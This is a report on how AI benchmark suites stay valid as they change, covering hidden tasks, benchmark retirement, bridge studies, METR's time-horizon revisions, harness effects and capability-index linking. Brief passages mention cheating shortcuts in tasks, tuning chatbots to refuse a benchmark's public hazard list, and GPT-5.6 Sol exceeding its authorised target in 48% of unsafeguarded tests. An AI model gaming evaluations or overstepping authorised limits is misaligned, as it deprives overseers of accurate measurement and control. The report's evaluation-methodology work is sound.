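In mid-2026 MLCommons still presented the main safety test as version 1.0. This is reasonable if the hazards and the grading rules haven't changed. But if MLCommons replaces hidden prompts without changing the version number, two chatbots with version 1.0 grades may have answered different questions. A second number for the set of prompts, or its date, would let readers see the difference without revealing any prompts.

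### Keeping tasks hidden

A hidden task can still leak during testing, because evaluators must send the prompts for a closed model to its developer. METR reduces a similar risk with open models by using only hosting companies that agree to keep no data from its private tasks. Scores can also leak information, because a developer with unlimited attempts at a test can keep whatever changes raise the score. MLCommons therefore doesn't offer the official AILuminate test on demand.

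NIST has gone further with its AI Technology Evaluation, the government programme that tests models on unseen data. Developers submit their models to NIST, which runs them in a closed environment, so in principle the data never have to leave. The NIST (2026) road map, dated 24 July, divides participants into two groups. Data providers supply a task and an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, and learn how leading models do on that task. Model providers learn how their systems compare with others on the same data. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. NIST will publish the scores and their uncertainty on a leaderboard that names the models.

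The programme began with results from one model on three tests, which use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The evaluation period opened in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks in four phases but has set no dates, because the phases depend on capacity and interest. It tests models in the order they arrive, so an important new model might wait behind minor ones. NIST cautions that, with so few tests, good results on them don't predict good results elsewhere.

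The road map also has no rule for replacing a dataset that has become too easy. Sequestering data protects it from contamination but not from saturation. A leaderboard of hundreds of tasks could fill with tests that every model passes, unless NIST removes them or data providers keep supplying harder ones.

NIST's AI centre, recently renamed CAISSI, is also building hidden tests with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The best models answer about 67% correctly. Scale AI, which made the test with the centre, holds the data back because models overfit to widely circulated tests. But Scale has already evaluated roughly 30 leading models on it, and each run on a developer's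 own servers makes a fixed set of questions a little less secret.

Evaluators can limit this by rotating tasks. If they replace a quarter of the suite every three months, no task stays in use for more than a year. For a suite the size of METR's, which has 228 tasks, that means 57 new tasks every three months. METR added 73 in the ten months before January 2026, so it would have had to add tasks more than twice as fast. Rotation is more realistic for short prompts like AILuminate's, though replacing a quarter of its hidden English prompts would still take 3,000 new ones.

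The right replacement for a task depends on why the task was retired. After a leak, the best replacement is an unseen task of the same kind and difficulty. A saturated suite needs harder tasks. If an evaluator keeps replacing tasks with others of the same kind and difficulty, the suite will stay secret but eventually stop distinguishing between the best models.

### When to retire a suite

People often keep using a worn-out suite because everyone else does. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, point out that a developer has little reason to give up a test on which its models lead, and that the test's creators may want to protect their earlier work. They propose that evaluators, governments or industry groups formally deprecate such a benchmark, which means telling people to stop using it for current and future models. The proposal gives seven grounds.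 Besides saturation and contamination, they are:

- **Statistical bias.** A model can score well by exploiting an imbalance, for example by calling every case normal in a test where few cases are abnormal.
- **Annotation errors.** Too many of the reference answers are wrong. In one analysis of MMLU, 57% of the virology questions examined had errors.
- **Task obsolescence.** The task no longer matters, such as unscrambling letters in a test of reasoning.
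- **Invalidated assumptions.** The test simplifies real use in a way that no longer holds. Finding a single fact in a long document, for instance, is a poor stand-in for work that combines many facts.
- **Semantic drift.** The meaning of a task or its labels has changed over time.

A committee could keep part of a suite. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend removing leaked questions or rebalancing the sample where that would fix the problem. They think a suite should usually be retired in full if its task is obsolete or an assumption behind it has failed, because these changes would not make an irrelevant test relevant.

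Whoever retires the suite would then publish a report with the evidence, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read past results. The last step is to notify users, preferably where the suite first appeared, as journals do for retracted papers. If an outside body makes the decision, the suite's creators should be able to appeal to a named contact within a set time and propose partial retirement instead. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts involved.

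One proposal is for the European Union's AI Office to keep a list of deprecated safety benchmarks. Companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their published results after a deprecation notice. This would give retirement real force, but it would also give the Office considerable influence over which tests count, which is a good reason for the appeals process.

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately leave out thresholds and compare the criteria to case law, in which precedents accumulate. This suits a field with so many kinds of test, but a developer that likes an old benchmark can always argue that it isn't quite saturated. A standing committee could avoid most of these arguments by setting thresholds for its own suite in advance, before members know whose model would benefit. It might agree to retire the suite once the confidence intervals of the three best models overlap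 almost completely, or once a random check finds errors in more than a tenth of the tasks.

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, it followed several of these steps without a formal procedure, but the replacement it recommended turned out to be faulty too. A retirement notice that names an alternative in effect endorses it, so a committee should check a sample of the alternative's tasks before recommending it.

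### Letting models challenge the answers

Some suites could last longer if evaluators revised them continuously. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DeepFact* with a test of automatic fact-checkers, which judge whether the claims in long AI-written research reports are supported.

Huang and colleagues first asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge claims in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden checks with known answers, and most of these contained an error the researchers had inserted. The specialists got only 60.8% of the checks right, so a suite built on their unaided judgements would have had a poor answer key.

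The researchers then changed the specialists' job. When an AI fact-checker disagreed with the current answer, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. Accepted challenges led to a new version of the suite, and the fact-checker was scored only after that update. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden checks rose to 90.9% after four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers.

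The gain is large, but some of it may have come from the specialists seeing the same claims again. The method also carries a risk because the system that challenges an answer will be scored on it, so a persuasive but wrong challenge would raise the system's score and damage the suite. Hidden checks help by showing whether the auditors are becoming easier to fool. Errors that the models and the answer key share would survive every round, because nobody would challenge them.

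Continuous correction doesn't restore headroom either, because fixing the answer key doesn't make easy questions harder. A committee could use the method to keep old tasks accurate while its members spend their time on new ones.

### The "Benchmark Ceiling" model

New tasks may become harder to write as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model around this problem. They treat a benchmark score $s$ as a noisy signal of a model's true quality $q$:

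$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

Here $\xi$ is a systematic error, such as the boost from leaked tasks, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. When validity halves, the random part of the error doubles.

A task adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. Tasks that are far easier, or so hard that every model fails, don't distinguish between models. Contamination further reduces a task's contribution. As models improve, the useful information comes from harder and harder tasks. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a task rises more and more steeply with its difficulty. They argue that few experts have both deep knowledge of a field and a good sense of how AI systems fail.

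Validity then changes from one period to the next:

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,B_t + A$$

In each period, a suite loses a share $\delta$ of its validity, and renewal adds an amount $A$. The loss is faster when models improve quickly or tasks leak. Renewal depends on money, access to experts and how accountable the institution is. If $\delta$ and $A$ stayed constant, validity would settle at $A/\delta$. With the same renewal, a benchmark that lost 20% of its validity each quarter would end up half as valid as one that lost 10%, and its owner would have to double $A$ to make up the difference.

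In Esposito and Zhang's model, publishing live tasks increases $\delta$ because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedure increases $A$ because it makes the institution accountable. The procedure covers who governs the benchmark, how the institution chooses experts and tests for contamination, and when it retires tasks. They therefore recommend secret tasks, open procedures and independence from the companies whose models are tested. They also want public funding, because a private producer bears the full cost of a good benchmark and receives only part of the benefit.

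The recommendation is sensible, but the equations don't prove it. In their model, Esposito and Zhang assume that open procedures increase accountability and that accountability improves renewal, so the conclusion that open procedures improve validity follows from the assumptions. They have not measured $B$ or $\delta$ for any real benchmark.

Their data cover only the cost of experts. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, people who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. This gap suggests that skilled evaluators are scarce. It doesn't show that the cost of a benchmark task rises faster and faster as models improve, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems can take over some of the experts' work.

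The line between tasks and procedures is also less clear than it is in the model. AILuminate's list of hazards is part of its procedure, and because the list is public, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse exactly those topics. MLCommons needed a rule against this form of cheating.

More seriously, the model omits any improvement in validity from making tasks open. In practice, open tasks let outsiders find mistakes, although this doesn't guarantee validity. SWE-bench Verified had long-lived faults even though its tasks were public.

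Rotation partly solves this problem. When a task leaves the hidden pool, the evaluator can publish it with its reference answer and the models' results, much as NAEP releases some of its old questions. Outsiders would find errors in it too late to prevent the first misleading scores, but the evaluator could still correct those scores and look for the same mistakes in the tasks that remain hidden.

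## Keeping results comparable when the suite changes

Every new, corrected or retired task changes the test a little, so a higher score next year may come from better models or from changes to the suite. Ho sees an apparent paradox because only a constant measure can show change, but it gradually becomes less representative of what pupils learn.

New tasks, a new harness or a new way of calculating the results can each change a model's score even when the model is the same.

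### Three grades of bridge study

Ho divides bridge studies, which run old and new versions of a test side by side, into bronze, silver and gold. Suppose a programme tests pupils on paper in 2015 and wants to test them on screens from 2017.

| Grade | What pupils take | What remains if the versions aren't comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | In 2017, the new test with a few old tasks mixed in | A rough old trend up to 2017 and a rough starting point for a new one |
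| Silver | In 2017, both tests | A sound old trend up to 2017 and a starting point for a new one |
| Gold | Both tests in both years | Two trends from 2015 to 2017, one for each test |

Only the gold study can show whether the effect of switching from paper to screens changed between the two years, for example because pupils got used to screens. The Governing Board and NCES chose this design when NAEP made that switch.

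Ho would match the grade to the size of the change. Better statistical methods may need only a bronze study, a moderate revision of the framework may need silver, and a major revision or a new medium may need gold. If several big changes are due, he suggests making them one at a time, each with its own bridge. He also warns against the common practice of presenting bronze results as two trend lines with a step between them. Readers may assume they can join the lines by sliding one up or down, but a bronze study doesn't establish that they can.

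Shepard describes how NAEP's analysts run a bridge study. They randomly assign pupils to take the old test, the new test, or a mixture of the two, which lets them put old and new tasks on the same scale. They then check whether the old and new tests are equally difficult and reliable, and whether they give similar results for the main subgroups of pupils.

In almost every case, the analysts have decided the versions were similar enough to continue the trend. Shepard suspects the method may be too insensitive to support any other conclusion. The old and new versions share many tasks, and pupils who do well on one generally do well on the other. If a new version covers skills that few schools teach yet, the difference may not affect the results for years. NAEP has therefore started new trends only when experts judged that the definition of the subject had changed, and Shepard wants the Board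 to make this an explicit policy.

A bridge study for an AI suite could miss a change for similar reasons. Today's models might rank the same on both versions because no developer has trained for the new skills, and the rankings might diverge a few releases later. A good result is evidence that the two versions agree now, so a committee would have to repeat the study as models change.

### The moving window

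Ho wants scores to keep their meaning within any "moving window" of four to eight years, but doesn't think this year's results must be strictly comparable with those from the first year of the test. Analysts would reuse some tasks for several rounds to link the results, then retire them and use newer tasks as the link. The alternative is to keep one reference set forever and link every new version to it, but Ho expects that design to fail eventually because the reference tasks become outdated.

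For an AI suite, the window would be much shorter. If an evaluator replaces a quarter of the tasks every three months, versions six months apart share half their tasks and versions a year apart share none. Comparing results over more than a year would require a chain of bridges, each of which adds some error. If the error per bridge is 5%, the total after four bridges would be about 10% if the errors are independent, and more than 20% if they all go in the same direction.

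Shepard accepts the moving window but wants NCES and the Board to warn researchers about it. Researchers use NAEP scores to study policies over decades and may assume that "mathematics" has meant the same thing throughout.

### Scale or index

How much a chain of bridges matters depends on whether people use the results as a scale or as an index. On a scale, a score means that someone can do particular things. NAEP publishes descriptions of what pupils at different levels can do, and these become inaccurate if some kinds of task get easier while others don't.

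An index is a weighted average whose contents may change, such as Ho's example of the consumer price index. Statisticians eventually replaced rotary phones with mobile phones in the basket of goods, and they no longer need the price of a rotary phone to measure inflation. The index still shows how average prices are changing, though it may not describe any one household well, since people who don't drive hardly notice the price of petrol.

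Ho thinks NAEP can work in the same way. Its mathematics score already combines several topics with different trends. Since 2003, fourth-grade pupils have made steady progress with numbers, while recent declines in algebra, geometry and data have lowered the average. If a bridge study failed, the Board could still combine old and new results into an index, as long as it published the weights.

People use AI results as both indexes and scales. An economist tracking how fast the field is moving needs only an index. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards above a certain score needs a scale, because the promise means little if a more dangerous model would get the same score on next year's suite. METR's time horizon looks like a scale, since "two hours" sounds like the same ability whatever tasks are in the suite. A committee could let the tasks behind the public trend change gradually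 while keeping a separate, fixed set for each safety threshold. It would need to replace the fixed set with a gold bridge whenever the tasks leaked or became too easy.

### When to start a new trend

NAEP has tracked two mathematics trends since 1990, when its main assessment adopted more demanding frameworks. It kept the older test running as the Long-Term Trend. In a 2006 comparison, experts rated 70% of the older test's eighth-grade tasks as simple recall, compared with 42% of the main test's. At fourth grade, the figures were 56% and 45%.

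Shepard uses a study by Albert Beaton and James Chromy to show how this difference affected the results. They set the two trends equal in 1990 and followed them for almost 20 years. The main test showed larger gains, especially for the younger pupils. Shepard attributes this to the test's higher ceiling, which left more room for improvement. She argues that nobody could have detected these gains if the programme had kept only the old test or blended the two into one trend.

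Her explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence. The tests differed more in simple recall at eighth grade, but their trends diverged more at fourth grade. The main reading test was also more demanding than the older one, yet its trend was not significantly different. Shepard suggests that reading depends more than mathematics on what happens outside school.

Shepard sets out the arguments for and against restarting the trends with the Board's new mathematics and reading frameworks for 2026. The existing trends would be 36 and 34 years old by then, and the Board probably wouldn't have another chance to restart them for at least a decade. Research on how children learn had changed greatly since the trends began, and the new frameworks described mathematical reasoning explicitly enough to allow better tests of it.

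On the other hand, most users care more about comparing 2024, 2026 and 2028 with each other than with 1990. Teaching changes slowly, and most of the tasks in the new tests would be familiar. Shepard thinks the natural time to start a new trend was around 2010, when the Common Core appeared, and that the Board missed it. Restarting the trend in 2026 with only slightly different tasks might not give a more accurate picture.

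METR faced a similar question with its November 2026 update, which included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If an evaluator combined such tasks with coding tasks in a single trend, readers couldn't tell whether a rise came from better coding or better judgement. Adding these tasks also intentionally changes what the suite measures, so by Shepard's reasoning the new suite should have a separate trend even if results on the two kinds of task agree in a bridge study.

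### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR documented its January 2026 revision in enough detail to show how changing a suite can affect a trend. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take people, and 13 got both. The other 102 original tasks stayed the same and make up 45% of the new suite's 228 tasks.

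The revision mixed two kinds of change. Most of the updates and removals were repairs to tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Repairs should change old results, because those results were wrong. The 73 added tasks, which had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper, changed the mix of tasks that the horizon summarises. METR's before-and-after figures combine both effects. A comparison using only the 102 unchanged tasks would help to separate them.

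METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models from the first version, and six are enough to show the pattern. Horizons are in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets, and the numbers after GPT-4 are version dates.

| Model | Change | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
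| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models' horizons fell and the recent models' rose, so the trend became steeper. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. METR used slightly different sets of models for the two versions, but that can't fully explain the change. Between GPT-4 0314 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are in both sets, the horizon grew about 54-fold in the first version and 91-fold in the second.

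The revision also changed how individual models compare. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's in the first version of the suite, but only 50% longer in the second. The later GPT-4 had seemed clearly better than the earlier one, but the two differed little on the new suite.

METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates for both trends. Those earliest points strongly influence the slope of the fitted line.

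METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall, enough to justify slightly changing the quantity it estimates. This is reasonable, but it makes the measured speed of AI progress depend partly on which tasks happened to be ready. A standing committee could reduce this dependence by fixing the mix of tasks in advance, for example the share in each field and length range, and requiring new tasks to match it.

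METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but cautions that this interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should differ by less.

The large percentage changes in GPT-4's horizon may overstate how much its measured ability changed. Its horizons are all near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length has little effect on difficulty. If a three-minute task is about as hard for a model as a nine-minute one, changing a few tasks can move its horizon from nine minutes to three with little change in its measured ability. GPT-5's horizons are well outside this range, so its 55% rise is harder to explain this way. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty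 against task length, especially when a suite adds longer tasks.

Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend less than changes to the tasks do. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger on the forum LessWrong, varied METR's assumptions about these times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, compared with about 20% when the tasks were changed. This is one person's analysis with mostly AI-written code, so it needs checking. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

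### Separating the tasks from the harness

METR moved from the Vivaria harness to Inspect at the same time as it changed its suite, and it ran o3 on all four combinations of suite and harness. If it had published only the old suite's result under Vivaria and the new suite's result under Inspect, readers couldn't have told which change caused the difference.

| o3's horizon, in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
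|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| New suite | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) |

o3's horizon rises by 27% from the top left of the table (old suite, Vivaria) to the bottom right (new suite, Inspect). Comparing the rows shows the effect of the suite, which raised the horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. Comparing the columns shows the effect of the harness. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old suite and raised it by 3% on the new one. Taking the geometric mean of each pair gives a rise of about 37% from the suite and a fall of about 8% from the harness, which multiply to the total rise of 27%.

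The effect of the harness depends on the suite, which the averages don't show. If METR had switched the harness before the suite, o3 would have appeared to get worse by a sixth. The same harness change would have seemed harmless after the switch to the new suite.

The confidence intervals are wide, with each upper limit between 2.7 and 3.8 times the lower limit, and all four overlap. But they mostly describe how the horizon might vary with different tasks. When METR runs the same tasks under two harnesses, much of that variation cancels out, so comparing the intervals makes the difference between harnesses look more uncertain than it is. METR's significant result for o3 came from a task-by-task comparison on the old suite, which avoids this problem. The percentages above are still only rough estimates.

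The new harness affected other models differently. On the old suite, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, although the task-by-task comparison showed no significant difference for Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator therefore can't convert old results with a single factor estimated from o3. METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the changes between versions. The results on the new suite fit that conclusion, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all had nearly the same horizon under both harnesses.

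A committee that wants to know the effect of each change could require all four combinations for a few models of different strength. If the suite is expensive to run, the committee might require only two or three models, but they should come from different developers.

### A correction to the analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR's results changed again, although neither the suite nor the harness had. When fitting each model's success curve, its software had been maximising

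$$C \cdot \text{log-likelihood} - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term, a penalty on the steepness $\beta$, made every curve a little too shallow. This mattered most for the strongest models, because the suite has few tasks they usually fail, so the results only loosely constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Their shallower curves fell to 50% at a longer task length, which gave them a longer horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon.

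METR reports that removing the penalty's effect cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January table above therefore overstates some of the recent horizons. The correction should also lengthen the January doubling times slightly, because it lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones.

An evaluator can keep results comparable much more easily after a change in analysis than after a change in tasks or harness, because it doesn't have to rerun any models. It only needs to keep the results of every run, apply the new method to all of them, and publish the old and new figures together. METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can try their own methods.

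METR's checks show how sensitive its method is near the top of the suite. In one check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Claude Opus 4.6. This made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow partly because the model had failed a few very easy tasks. Without those failures, METR's software fitted a steeper curve, which fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

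When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. An evaluator with that much freedom over its method could substantially raise or lower a leading model's result while making only defensible choices. A committee should ask the evaluator to choose its method before the results come in.

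### Retesting old models

AI evaluators have an advantage over schools because they can store the models they test unchanged. A child who was nine in 1990 can't take the 2026 test as a nine-year-old, so a school programme has to run both tests at the right time or lose the chance of a gold bridge. But an evaluator can write a new suite in 2026 and run it on a stored model from 2023, filling in the missing half of a gold bridge years later. A new trend for judgement tasks, for example, could start with several years of history.

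Retesting old models on new tasks is also less vulnerable to contamination than testing new models on old tasks, which they may have seen in training. An old model can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended, though it may still find the answers if it can look them up during the test.

But an evaluator can only retest a model it can still run. METR gave three reasons for leaving out 19 of its 33 models. Some had been withdrawn. Some early models couldn't use tools in the usual way, so they would have needed major changes to the harness. Others had been so far behind the leading models that they would hardly have affected the trend.

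METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. It hadn't yet moved to Inspect, so it used Vivaria. These two results therefore come from a different harness than the rest, and METR can no longer test how much that matters. Given the effect of Inspect on GPT-4o's results, the difference might not be trivial.

Once a developer withdraws a model, evaluators can't run it on a new suite, so its last result stays in the old suite's units. They can join that result to a newer trend, as METR did with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they can't check the join. If developers withdraw most models within a few years, long trends will increasingly rely on such joins.

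A developer's promise to preserve old models would help only if it covered more than storing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An evaluator also needs the software that ran the model, its original settings and permission to use it. If the developer moved the model to new hardware or compressed it to save money, the evaluator would need to check that it still gave the same results. Before ending access, the developer should give enough notice for a last round of tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, so a few months' notice would probably be enough if the new tasks were ready.

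Without waiting for such promises, a committee can keep its own reference group of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and run them on every version of the suite. MLCommons uses OLMo in a similar way to check whether new prompts are harder. But a group of only open models would leave out the closed models that often lead. Open models may also respond differently to a change of tasks, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The reference group should therefore include closed models while they remain available.

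### Linking benchmarks through shared models

An evaluator can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as the tests are linked by other models that took more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method to combine many benchmarks. Anson Ho (Epoch AI), Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those in the index, paid for the work.

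The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a much gentler slope.

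Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model B takes only the older one, Model C takes only the newer one, and each scores 50%. Model A takes both and scores 80% on the older and 20% on the newer. By the formula, A is about 14 points above B, and C is about 14 points above A, so C is about 28 points above B even though they have no benchmark in common.

This comparison depends entirely on A. Suppose A's developer had trained it especially for the older benchmark, and its general ability would have earned only 65% there. A's true lead over B would then be about 6 points, and C's would be about 20 instead of 28. With many shared models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most of the models have the same bias.

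The real data have many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what running every model on every benchmark would have produced. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores close to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

The formula doesn't determine the units, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error on the index, and the margins for other models show how uncertain their positions are relative to these two.

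#### What the linking assumes

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is false. In their results, Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Linking coding and image benchmarks mainly through Claude models would therefore give a different result from linking them mainly through Gemini models.

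School testing has an example of this problem. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes an attempt to translate scores on the California Achievement Test into NAEP scores by comparing results in four states. A California score of 56 corresponded to 254, 260, 268 or 274 on NAEP, depending on the state. The largest difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to make an average pupil look well above average. The tests had different content, and different groups of pupils had taken them. Some other attempts to link tests worked much better. Researchers who linked NAEP to an international test predicted that 6% of Minnesota's eighth-grade pupils would be in the top tenth internationally in mathematics, and 7% were.

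A committee could check an AI link in a similar way by calculating it once with Claude models and once with Gemini models. If the two calculations put a new benchmark at very different points on the scale, a single capability score would not be enough. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, replaces that score with several skills and lets each benchmark weight them differently. This should better fit models whose skills are uneven, but evaluators would need more results to estimate the extra numbers, and readers would lose the simple ranking that makes the index popular.

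The method also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same. A Stanford AIMS Lab textbook on AI measurement lists outdated difficulty estimates among the problems the field has barely begun to address. If a benchmark leaks, it becomes easier for later models but not for earlier ones. Because the index gives each benchmark a single difficulty for the whole period, it would count at least part of the resulting rise in scores as progress.

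Shared models are also sometimes tested under different conditions on the two benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup but collects other scores from outside sources that use different harnesses. METR's results for o3 show that the harness can affect scores even when the tasks stay the same. Developers may also report only their best scores. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of this by including results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, whether the scores are high or low.

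The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. Their index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is reassuring, but both measures draw heavily on coding and similar technical work, so they could miss the same abilities.

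#### Scores that change afterwards

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch may also change the two reference models later. Recalculation makes good use of new evidence, but it is awkward for anyone who has tied a decision to a particular score. If a regulator set a threshold at 155, a model could cross it because of other models' results. The regulator would need to name a dated version of the index and compare it with its replacement before switching.

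Large claims already depend on this kind of linking. The Indian Express reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the index when it investigated the company. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison is valid only if a point gained represents as much progress for a recent model as for an older one. If the link placed the harder benchmarks too high, steady progress could look like acceleration. A reviewer should therefore recalculate the figure with different shared models, with a different curve, and with each of the newest benchmarks left out in turn.

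## When the tested system changes during the review

To link old and new results, an evaluator has to know which system produced each score. A result belongs to one checkpoint (the saved state of a model at one point in training) in a particular harness, with particular safeguards, tools and limits on cost. Developers and evaluators can change any of these without changing the system's name.

### What can change

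A developer may give outsiders a checkpoint to test, keep training the model, and release a later checkpoint. After release, the developer can also replace the model while keeping its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek could use the name `deepseek-chat` for nineteen months while the company replaced the model behind it through ten documented releases. A committee member who tried `deepseek-chat` a few months after an evaluation might well have used a different model from the one evaluated.

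The choice of host can also affect safety results. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to GPT-5 by default, but OpenAI's service does not, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold on the other.

Safeguards often change at release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol using both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails, while the public gets a model with safeguards on. Published figures can combine results from versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final version of Claude Opus 4.7, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but the scores don't all come from one version. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol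 had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in none. That sentence gives the safeguard setting only for Sol, so readers can't tell from it whether the two models were tested under the same conditions.

Users may connect a released model to tools that the evaluators never tried, or let it use far more tokens (pieces of text) than the evaluators did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main suite of hacking tasks, a limit that a real attacker would not have to respect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

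### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The harness can change a model's score a lot. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, using different harnesses.

The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. With this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

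| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, because the first run used maximum effort and the second used high effort. When both use maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Effort affects the score a great deal under the Standard harness and hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, so a committee couldn't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, by 34% to 60%.

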